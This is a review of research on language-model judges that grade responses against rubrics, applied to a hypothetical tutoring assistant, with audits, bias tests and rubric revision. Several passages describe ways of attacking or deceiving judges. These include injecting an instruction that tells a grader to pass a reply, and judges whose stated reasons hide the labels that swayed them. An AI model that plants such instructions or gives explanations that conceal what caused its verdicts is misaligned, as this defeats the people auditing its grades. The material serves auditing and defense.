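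Only the planet case is clearly the judge's fault. The human rubrics were lists without weights or a rule for ties, so in the football and hydration cases the judge had to choose which item took priority. The test also required the judge to pick A or B, so it couldn't reject both. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each error occurs, so the four cases are better evidence that these errors exist than that they are common.

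Explicit aggregation prevents much of this, because a judge that gives verdicts only on C1 to C4 can't let a good explanation make up for failing C2. The program that adds up the verdicts can also report a tie, or reject both replies if neither reaches the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest marking some criteria as binding and giving the others explicit weights, but they didn't test this. For judges that give an overall score, Roy and colleagues recommend including a sentence that limits the total to 2 out of 5 whenever the core criterion scores below 3. Neither method helps if the judge gives the wrong verdict on C2.

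### Verdicts that do not follow the response

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* examined how much a judge's individual verdicts depend on the response being graded. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checked answers from four other small models against HealthBench criteria. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on criteria the judge marked as met and those it marked as unmet, was between 80 and 88 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The criteria marked as unmet tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

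This finding is less damaging than it looks because small models rarely do some of the things physicians ask for. Even a perfect judge would mark those criteria as unmet nearly every time, and a classifier could learn which ones they are. The researchers therefore had to change the answers to test whether the judge was reading them.

Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each of 500 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. An accurate judge would pass the first and fail the second. The judge did this for 37.7 per cent of the 493 usable pairs. It passed both answers in 21.7 per cent, failed both in 22.7 per cent, and failed the first but passed the second in 17.8 per cent.

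These figures mean the judge was right about roughly 60 per cent of individual answers. The test is demanding because the judge has to get both verdicts in a pair right. Guessing would succeed in 25 per cent of pairs, and a judge that was right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would succeed in 81 per cent. Some of Mistral-7B's answers may also not have done what they were meant to, although the researchers checked the pairs. Still, 60 per cent is far too low for a judge used to train a tutor.

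When the researchers reversed a criterion and the verdict stayed the same, the judge had almost always marked both versions as unmet. Some of those verdicts may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions emergency care neither recommends it nor advises against it, so it meets neither version of the criterion.

### Renumbering the levels

A judge may also ignore the descriptions of a rubric's graded levels. If it reads them, a scale on which 5 means excellent is equivalent to one on which 1 does. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score the same responses on both scales. They then converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale (6 − s for five levels).

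Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the team also had each judge score the responses a second time on the normal scale. The effect of reversal is then

agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run.

When GPT-4o-mini scored summaries of news articles, its two normal runs agreed 90.1 per cent of the time, and its normal and reversed runs agreed 65.2 per cent. The 24.9-point difference means that renumbering changed roughly one score in four beyond the judge's usual variation. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference was positive in 34 of 35 cases and above the team's 2-point threshold in 30.

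GPT-5.4 did much better on the summaries, with a difference of only 4.2 points, but its difference was 15.5 points on a benchmark with a ten-point scale, where scores have more room to differ. Size alone didn't help, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was more affected than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks.

The type of criterion also mattered. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking whether the claims matched the source article, and most affected when assessing coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that criteria are more robust when the judge can compare the response with something outside it. If that is right, C3 should be safer than C4, because a judge can compare the suggested next step with the student's notes but has to form its own idea of a fitting tone.

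The remedy is to score each response on both scales and average the results. This increased accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark and lowered it in two. On RewardBench, it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 85.2 to 88.5 per cent. Averaging also produces fewer ties, which may explain part of the gain, and it doubles the cost. A rubric with yes-or-no criteria avoids numbered levels, but the team didn't test whether such verdicts have a similar bias. That bias seems most likely in criteria with negative points.

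### One relevant line among two hundred

The tutor's rubric has four criteria, but a school might prefer to give the judge its whole handbook for tutors. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the part of a long description that matters. They built 288 user profiles, each with about 200 statements of a person's values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences, such as warm rather than cold. GPT-4o wrote responses to 24 questions, including whether family is important, that differed in values, style or both. Four general-purpose language models and two reward models then had to choose the response that suited the user. There were 165,888 comparisons in all.

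Accuracy was above 99 per cent when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, but even the best model stayed below 75 per cent when it contained the full profile. Both prompts included the relevant preferences, so the other statements in the profile must have lowered accuracy. The first figure is high partly because the team kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant preferences. This filter also means that the comparisons were clear, yet models given the full profile still failed on at least a quarter of them.

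Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values. It helped Qwen-2.5-7B by 2 to 4 points. It didn't help the other two general-purpose models, although the team had limited how much one of them, Gemini-2.5-Flash, could reason.

The team also removed the profiles to see what the models preferred by default. They leaned towards secular values, such as giving God little importance, and most favoured long, formal and difficult text. GPT-4.1-Mini also favoured confident answers. Unlike the rest, Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred concise answers.

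When the models had the full profile and had to choose between a response that matched the user's values and one that matched the user's style, they tended to choose the style match. Without instructions on which mattered more, they chose the style match more often than the values match by an average of 33 points. The bias remained when the profile had only four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section doesn't explain it.

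### What this suggests about roles

None of these studies gave a judge the standard of a role such as tutor, so what follows is inference.

A long role document probably makes it harder for a judge to apply the rule that matters. In a tutor's handbook, the rule on graded work might be one line among pages about privacy, tone and attendance. Consistent with this, Pitis and colleagues found that the user profiles they tested were less accurate guides than criteria written for each request. A school could keep the handbook for its staff and give the judge a short rubric based on it. It could also have a program select the relevant lines for each request. If the program left out C2, however, the fault would be in the rubric instead of in the judge's reading of it.

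Execution errors are likely to do more harm in a role that asks for brevity, restraint or refusal. The finished film response is long, polished and confident, and it does what the student asked, while the coaching reply is short and ends with a question. A judge that falls back on its defaults will therefore tend to err in favour of the finished text. If it does this in one case out of ten, its accuracy drops by up to 10 points under the tutor's rubric but stays the same under the copy editor's, where the default choice is also the right one. An average over both roles would hide most of the problem. The same errors would affect a clinical assistant that should keep answers short, or admit that it can't make a diagnosis from a message.

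The safety results from RubricBench are somewhat encouraging. Most judges also prefer answers to refusals, but a clear human-written rubric was enough to make them choose correctly at least nine times out of ten. Judges' default preferences may cause errors mostly when the rubric is vague or doesn't cover the case.

The closest evidence on roles comes from Pan, Lin and colleagues, who sorted the criteria in RubricEval by type, including whether a response kept to an assigned role or persona. Three of the four judges they analysed were 4 to 6 points less accurate on these role criteria than overall, while GPT-4o was about as accurate as usual. The best of the four, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81.6 per cent of the time. The team thinks such criteria often lack a clear definition of success, which would be a fault in the rubric. Keeping to a persona is also mostly about how an assistant speaks,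 whereas C2 concerns what it may do.

### Do newer judges still make these errors?

Some of the failures may reflect weak judges, since many of the judges in these studies are small or old. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is far weaker than the models a developer would use today, and the models in EVALUESTEER date from 2025 or earlier.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this objection in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They collected 2,458 human verdicts, each on whether one response met one criterion. Some responses were research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others were records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,000 tokens. The table gives balanced accuracy. The human figures measure how well individual annotators matched the final labels.

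| Judge | Research reports (%) | Coding records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The objection is largely right about clear yes-or-no criteria. Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing, much like the small judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, but the best judge for each type of text was close to human accuracy. Newer models are also better on borderline cases. On the hard part of RubricEval, GPT-4o scored 56.0 per cent, GPT-5.1 72.3 and Gemini-3-Pro 83.0. However, two other models set the labels. When people checked a sample of the benchmark's labels, they agreed only 85 per cent of the time.

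However, Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check, so their test provides little evidence about a criterion like C4. They also found that the strongest judges still make two kinds of error. One is accepting partial success. In an example they adapted from a real case, an assistant was told not to reveal secret keys and not to mention this rule to the user. It refused to paste a key, but quoted the rule while refusing. The criterion required the assistant not to quote its instructions, but the judge passed it because it hadn't revealed the key. The other error is adding requirements that aren't in the rubric. For example, a judge might fail the tutor's coaching reply on C3 for offering one next step instead of a full plan.

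Newer judges do much worse when criteria call for graded judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On essays by English learners, the judges matched the rounded average of the human raters 14 to 30 per cent of the time, while an individual rater matched the average of the others 51 per cent of the time. On all seven sets of graded responses, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. Using more reasoning or each developer's more expensive model did not change this pattern. Even on yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, the three judges agreed with the physicians' majority only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

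The judges gave lower marks than people on most of the graded sets, but this may not be an execution error. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unwritten marking conventions could produce such a difference. The human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges had a rewritten rubric. If experienced markers forgive small grammatical mistakes and nobody wrote this down, a stronger judge can't learn the convention by reading the rubric more carefully.

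### What reduces the errors

In tests by Pan, Lin and colleagues, judges were much more accurate when they assessed each criterion in a separate call and wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. With written reasoning throughout, switching from one call for all the criteria to separate calls raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70.4 to 82.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent. With separate calls, adding written reasoning raised accuracy by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen. With both changes, three judges that had scored the same model's responses up to 25 points apart came within 12 points of each other.

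Separate calls help more when the text is long. With four or five criteria per call, all six judges that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. The effect was small and mixed on the research reports, which were shorter. A tutor's reply is usually much shorter than either, but a judge that reads a whole term's conversation with a student might lose accuracy as the judges did on the coding records.

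Stricter prompt wording is less dependable. Telling the judge to require that each criterion be explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding records but lowered Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2. A school should therefore test such an instruction on its own judge, using replies that teachers have already marked.

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Further votes add little because they only remove random variation. If the judge misreads C2 the same way every time, the majority verdict will reflect that misreading.

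A panel of different judges might correct such errors, but the evidence is divided. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16 per cent on research reports and 21 per cent on coding records. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the items two decision models got most confidently wrong, more than 85 per cent of the language-model judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about half if errors were independent. The two studies measure overlap differently, but the kind of criterion may also explain the contrast. Judges seem to make separate, occasional errors when criteria are clear, but to share an interpretation that people don't when criteria are vague. A panel would only confirm that shared interpretation.

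When judges share a misreading, the rubric has to change, and examples marked by people seem to be a better guide than a model's own opinion. Asgari and colleagues gave Opus 36 reports marked as pass or fail, with the judge's verdicts on them, and asked it to revise a rubric. Among other changes, Opus added a criterion that reports mention every real weakness in the system. The new rubric caught every report that left out a risk its author hadn't anticipated. When models reviewed that rubric without marked examples, they deleted the criterion as vague, and the share of such reports caught fell to between 8 and 25 per cent. A similar review of the handwritten rubric added demands such as advice on repairs, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97 to 6 per cent.

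## Can an outsider check which norms a judge applied?

A parent or regulator can read the tutor's rubric to learn which norms the judge should apply. To find out which norms it did apply, they also need the criterion record, which contains the judge's verdict on each criterion for each reply and any reasons it wrote. They need evidence of what caused those verdicts too, because a judge can write reasons that didn't influence its decision.

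Suppose the judge gives a high mark to reply A, in which the assistant writes the student's film response and suggests adding a scene. A parent can see from the rubric that C2 forbids text ready to submit. From the record, the parent could see whether the judge passed reply A on C2, or failed it and gave a high mark anyway. If the judge's stated reason for passing it was that "the student still has to add a scene", the parent couldn't tell whether that reason or the reply's length and polish determined the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features that determined the verdict, and rationalized if it persuades people but cites features that didn't determine the verdict.

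If a developer publishes only the rubric, outsiders can therefore criticize the norms but not how the judge applied them. This is still useful because a parent, for example, could notice that none of the tutor's four criteria covers accuracy.

### Does the overall mark follow from the criteria?

When a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall mark, an auditor can check whether they fit together. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the degree of fit schematic adherence. For each response i, let oᵢ be the overall mark and fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ the scores that the same judge gave on k criteria. The auditor looks for the weights β that best predict the overall marks:

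oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the part of the mark that the criteria leave unexplained. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in overall marks that the prediction explains,

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²,

where ôᵢ is the predicted mark and ō is the average mark. A value of 1 means that the criterion scores predict every mark exactly, and 0 means that they don't help at all. The team also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact, and used whichever R² was higher.

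Suppose a judge gives overall marks out of 10 to eight replies that differ only on C2 (no text ready to submit) and C4 (tone).

| C2 | C4 | Marks for two replies | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 9 and 7 | 8 |
| Pass | Fail | 8 and 6 | 7 |
| Fail | Pass | 5 and 3 | 4 |
| Fail | Fail | 4 and 2 | 3 |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the best prediction of the mark is 3 + 4 × C2 + 1 × C4. Each prediction is off by 1, and the squared errors add up to 8. The squared distances from the average mark of 5.5 add up to 42, so R² is 1 − 8/42, or about 0.81. The fitted weights match the tutor's rubric, which gives C2 four points and C4 one. An auditor has to check the weights as well as R², because a judge that gave tone four points and C2 one could have the same R².

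Feuer and colleagues applied the method to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single call, the judge compared each response with a baseline response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The ranges in the table cover two sets of compared models.

| Judge | Schematic adherence (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
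| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

All four judges are now old. The closest newer measurement is in *JudgeProfile* (2026), which predicted judges' choices between two responses from their verdicts on separate attributes. The predictions were right about 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so this figure is not comparable with an R² of 0.82. The fitted weights were very stable within each judge but differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Each judge can therefore be consistent while having different priorities from another, and an auditor who tests one learns little about the other. *JudgeProfile* also warns that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its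 internal computation.

### What a low or high value proves

A low R² shows that the recorded criterion scores don't account for the overall marks, at least not through one fixed formula. An auditor then can't use the record to explain why a reply got its mark, though the mark may still be right.

In the example above, the two replies in each row got different marks despite the same results on the criteria. If the lower mark always went to the reply with a factual error about the film, the judge was considering something important that the rubric leaves out. If it always went to the shorter reply, the judge was probably biased towards length. R² is 0.81 in both cases. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) calls the unexplained part "implicit bias", which seems too strong without further evidence.

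Human markers can also produce low R² values. *Autorubric* reports a similar regression for teaching assistants' marks on four questions. R² was about 0.99 for three questions and 0.54 for the fourth. On the fourth, the assistants had reasonably given full marks to 13 correct answers but had not ticked any of the individual criteria, so the record was incomplete.

The instructions on Arena-Hard Auto may also have lowered the values. Under them, the judge had to consider how much each criterion should count in the relevant domain. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in letters would be following those instructions, but a single set of weights would predict its marks poorly.

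If a judge picks a winner first and then favours it on every criterion, R² will be close to 1 even though the criteria had no influence. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, so their judges barely distinguished one criterion from another. Newer judges may do better. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 separated four criteria about as sharply as experts did. But in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the halo effect varied by judge, from a correlation of 0.15 to one of 0.49.

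Averages can also hide the problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted the individual verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variation. A ranking of tutors could therefore seem to follow the rubric almost perfectly even if many individual marks did not.

If a program calculates the total from the verdicts on C1 to C4, R² is 1 by design. This is a good reason to use a weighted sum, but the auditor still has to find out whether the verdicts are right and what caused them.

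### When the stated reasons omit the cause

An auditor can test a suspected cause by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with invented labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. Below each pair, they added a sentence labeling each response, for example saying that a human wrote one and a language model wrote the other. The judge had to choose the better response and briefly explain its choice. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

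The team defines two rates. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but the published tables give a net figure. If a judge chooses the first response in 60 per cent of pairs when that response is labelled "new" and 40 per cent when it is labelled "old", the net shift is 20 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the true share of changed verdicts may be higher. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. The table gives the results for creative writing, with shifts in points and mentions in per cent.

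| Judge | New over old: shift | Mentions | Human over AI: shift | Mentions | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

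Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift for dates, but its explanations never mentioned them. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had only small and inconsistent effects. On the factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned some labels much more often, but mentioning a label did not prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its explanations on these questions, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

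This is strong evidence that nobody could have audited these judges just by reading their explanations. However, all six are older models, and none was given a rubric for a role. They were asked which response was better overall, which leaves more room for irrelevant influences than asking whether a reply contains text ready to submit. Using such a label can also be reasonable, since an expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be right, but an honest explanation would still mention it.

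Anyone repeating the test should first measure how often verdicts change between identical runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6 per cent of verdicts changed between runs when judges generated text with ordinary randomness. Marioriyad and colleagues turned this randomness off.

Passing a label test isn't enough, because a judge that gave every reply the same verdict would pass it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the opposite test, in which a small edit should change the verdict. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. The team set each judge's pass mark so that at least 90 per cent of its verdicts would stay the same after irrelevant edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 per cent of irrelevant edits but changed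 after only 31.9 per cent of relevant ones. A less strict setting would have caught more relevant edits but also produced more false alarms.

The judges were better at noticing when a claim came to cover more cases than when it became more certain. A judge grading a tutor could similarly fail to notice when a few added words turn an outline into a finished paragraph.

### Fixing the rubric and citing evidence

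Developers can also make the record easier to check. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a system that works in three stages.

First, a language model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, with rules for the evidence each item requires. The system then locks the checklist and stores a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so an outsider can confirm that the judge received the same checklist for every response. Second, the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the response. A program checks the citations where it can. Third, a regression fitted to 200 human-scored responses converts the results to the human scale.

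The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human scores. The measure corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. In the middle column, the team applied the same conversion to scores the judge gave directly from the rubric.

| Task | Direct score | Direct score, converted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
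| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The conversion accounts for only part of the improvement. Another checklist method did better than RULERS on summaries, though, when Llama models were the judges. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on argumentative essays from 0.71 to 0.68, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The main reason to require evidence is therefore that it lets people check the verdicts.

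Citations can also be wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had to name the step of the response that each of its verdicts concerned. Two of the researchers checked 664 verdicts and agreed with 89.3 per cent of them. When both the judge and the researchers named a step, they chose the same one 80.7 per cent of the time.

The third stage of RULERS makes an audit harder because the final score is no longer a simple sum of the checklist results. If the teachers who provide the 200 scores tend to reward polished writing, the regression may give more weight to items that correlate with polished writing, even though the published rubric hasn't changed. A school that wants to keep its declared weights could use the teachers' scores only to find misread criteria.

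### Safeguards from law exams

Law examiners have to justify their grades to candidates, and sometimes to courts. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews automatic grading of written law answers and proposes seven safeguards:

- a rubric of separate criteria that gives credit for arguments
- quotations that a program checks against the answer
- tests with known outcomes
- repeated runs
- comparison with independent human grades
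- an examiner who makes the final decision
- a log of every grade.

Each has some support in earlier research, but nobody has yet tested the full combination.

In the quotation check, a program can confirm that a passage exists, but a person still has to decide whether it means what the judge claims and whether it deserves the points. A law student might, for example, state a rule only to reject it. Omissions are also hard to check because there is no passage to quote. Under a prohibition such as C2, a judge can quote the finished paragraph when it fails reply A, but it has nothing to quote when it passes a coaching reply that doesn't contain one. Nagl also recommends treating a false quotation as a fault in the grading system, so that the candidate never loses points for it.

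Tests with known outcomes seem especially useful for professional roles. An empty answer should score close to zero, and a reference answer should score high. Padding should not raise the score, but removing a decisive reason should lower it. A sound answer that uses an unusual approach should keep its credit. For the tutor, one such test could use a reply that gives the student a line of Python so they can get on with the real problem. Another test should hide an instruction to the judge inside the reply. Nagl cites research in which such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time.

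A Polish study that Nagl describes shows why a person should decide the grade. An AI judge that had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Under German law, an examiner has to read every exam script personally and decide the grade. Nagl recommends that examiners form a view before they see the AI judge's proposal, since second markers tend to move towards a grade they already know.

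Gunjal and colleagues' method needs about 320,000 scores for a single pass through its training prompts, which is too many for people to review during training. For a tutor, teachers could instead review a random sample and decide disputed cases. If they reviewed only the cases where the judge is uncertain, they would miss its confident mistakes.

The log should include the versions of the rubric and the judge, the prompt, the quotations and the original verdict. If a person changed the result, the log should also record whether they were correcting the judge, changing the rubric or making an exception. Otherwise, a school might rewrite C2 after a series of errors that had nothing to do with its wording.

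### An audit of the tutor's rubric

To check the judge that a company uses to train its tutor, for example, a regulator needs the rubric with its aggregation rule, the judge's full prompt, a random sample of recorded verdicts and permission to submit its own replies for scoring. It also needs to know the exact version of the judge, because replacing the judge can change the scores of identical responses (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*).

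| Check | What it could detect |
|---|---|
| Recalculate scores from the recorded verdicts and weights | An undisclosed rule or an error in the program |
| Have teachers mark the sample on C1 to C4 without seeing the verdicts | A criterion that the judge reads differently from teachers |
| Add a finished paragraph to a coaching reply | Failure to notice a breach of C2 |
| Reword a reply without changing the help it gives | Verdicts that depend on style |
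| Attribute one reply to a senior teacher and the other to a trainee, then swap the labels | Undue deference to authority |
| Add a sentence telling the judge to pass the reply | Vulnerability to manipulation |
| Submit the same reply several times | Random changes in the verdict |

The number of test replies limits what the regulator can conclude. If the judge catches every breach of C2 in 100 varied replies, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 3 per cent of similar breaches. With 300 replies, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. Even a low miss rate could matter, since a tutor in training may find and repeat whatever kind of breach the judge misses.

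These checks can only detect causes that somebody thought to test. Researchers with access to a judge's weights can look for other causes by studying its internal activity. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* examines Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 this way and finds that the internal features associated with one criterion mostly differ from those associated with another. This makes it more plausible that the two judges treat the criteria as distinct, but it doesn't identify what caused the verdict on a particular reply.

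### Auditing a scalar reward model

Most of these checks would also work on a scalar reward model. The regulator could edit replies, swap labels and see how the reward changes. It could also have teachers mark replies on C1 to C4 and regress the reward on their marks. In one respect, this regression is better evidence than a judge's schematic adherence, because the criterion scores come from people rather than the system under audit. A scalar model normally gives the same reply the same reward each time. The regulator could also inspect the comparisons used to train the model and the instructions given to annotators.

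The main advantage of a rubric-reading judge is that a dispute about a reply can focus on a single verdict. If the judge passes reply A on C2, a teacher can point to the finished paragraph and the criterion it breaks. If a scalar model gives reply A a reward of 2.3, the teacher can say the number is too high, but can't tell whether the model missed the finished text or gave more weight to the friendly tone. If the developer published the annotators' guidelines as the intended standard, the teacher could appeal to them, but would still have no verdict on each part.

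This advantage depends on people testing the verdicts. A sensible explanation can make a wrong score look justified, and a parent who reads the explanation may be less likely to question the score than a parent who sees only a number.

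## Does editing the rubric change the behaviour it was meant to change?

Suppose teachers notice that the judge passes polished film responses that are missing one sentence. They tighten C2, which had only forbidden text ready to submit. The judge reads the rubric on every call, so it may apply the new wording on the next one. But the edit doesn't change a tutor that has finished training, because the judge's old verdicts shaped the tutor's weights. Students will keep getting nearly finished paragraphs until the developer retrains the tutor.

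### Classifiers that read the policy each time

Safety classifiers show how quickly a change of wording can take effect. These models label messages or replies as acceptable or not, and an application uses the labels to decide what to block. Most of them apply a fixed list of harms that they learned in training. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier with 3 billion parameters that instead receives a yes-or-no question along with the content, such as whether the text promotes violence. A program takes the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and computes

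s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The content counts as a violation if s is above 0.5. An operator can therefore change the policy by changing the question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a whole written policy and reasons about it before giving a label.

The classifier Shieldstral was trained on pairs of examples with the same content but different questions and different correct answers. For example, a text that encourages burning down a building while people sleep gets a "yes" for encouraging physical violence and a "no" for a neighbouring category. On a test with 52 categories designed separately from the training ones, Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3 per cent. (F1 combines the share of violations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right.) Each category had one fixed question, so the test shows that the classifier can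 switch between questions, but not whether it would follow a small edit to a question or ignore a harmless rewording.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) compared the verdicts of three classifiers that don't read a policy (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) with labels from GPT-5-Nano, which applied a deployer's written policy to the same conversations. Depending on the classifier and the dataset, 7 to 21 per cent of the verdicts disagreed with the policy labels. GPT-5-Nano matched human labels 92 to 93 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreements may be its own mistakes.

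They also added a clause to the policy that makes it a violation to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver weren't trained on this rule, and on one dataset they caught violations of it about 12 points less often than violations of rules from their training. Rewriting the policy couldn't help, because neither classifier reads it. Sandoval and Topcu instead trained small predictors on each classifier's internal activity, using examples labelled under the new policy. One predictor estimates whether a "safe" verdict is wrong, another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts, and a program reverses the verdicts that are probably wrong.

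The correction reduced overall disagreement to between 5 and 8 per cent. On that dataset, it brought the detection rate for the added clause to within 1.8 points of the rate for the rules from training. It needs labelled examples and access to the classifier's internal activity, and it can make a classifier too strict. On the same dataset, the share of acceptable items that Beaver blocked rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent. With a judge that reads its rubric, a school would need marked replies only to check that the judge applies the new clause.

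### A trained model keeps the old standard

Deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI described in December 2024, is an early example of the delayed effect. Developers first had a model answer prompts that included a safety specification, and a judge given the same specification filtered the answers. They then trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers without the specification in the prompts. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the judge again used the specification to score the model's answers. The finished model relies on what it learned of the specification in training. If OpenAI revised a clause, the judge could apply the new version immediately, but the model would keep using the old one until it was retrained.

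Retraining may not remove the old standard completely either. Suppose a friendly reply explains the purpose of the assignment, suggests a next step and includes a paragraph with one sentence missing. It scores 1.0 under the old C2 and 0.6 under the new one, while a curt coaching reply scores 0.9 under both. By Zeng and colleagues' formula with β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the friendly reply over the curt one by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, under the old rubric and by exp(−0.3/0.1), or about 0.05, under the new one.

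If both replies were equally likely at first, a developer who starts again from the original model gets a tutor that is 20 times as likely to coach as to give the other reply. If the developer instead continues from the existing tutor and penalises drift away from it, the two factors multiply to about 0.14, so the tutor is only about 7 times as likely to coach. The old C2 influences this tutor as much as the new one does.

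*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) presents a method that revises rubrics for medical questions while a model trains on them. To test the final rubric alone, Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-4B, with only that rubric. The table gives scores on difficult HealthBench conversations and on questions about dental X-rays, for which they used the version of the model that reads images.

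| Training | HealthBench (%) | Dental X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Final rubric only | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary training with a fixed rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Rubric revised during training | 13.0 | 26.4 |

The final rubric improved the model less than an ordinary fixed one did. Fan and Yoon suggest that each revision helped because it addressed mistakes the model was making at the time. They ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even so, a rubric's latest text seems a poor guide to how a model trained on earlier versions will behave.

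There is little direct evidence on how well a single deliberate edit to a rubric carries through to a trained model. Yu and colleagues' case study, for instance, used one principle throughout. A developer who needs faster results could have the judge screen the tutor's replies before students see them, as a safety classifier does. The new C2 would then affect students immediately, but every reply would require extra calls to the judge.

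### What a good edit does

A good rubric edit changes the verdicts it was meant to change and no others. Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning should not change any verdicts.

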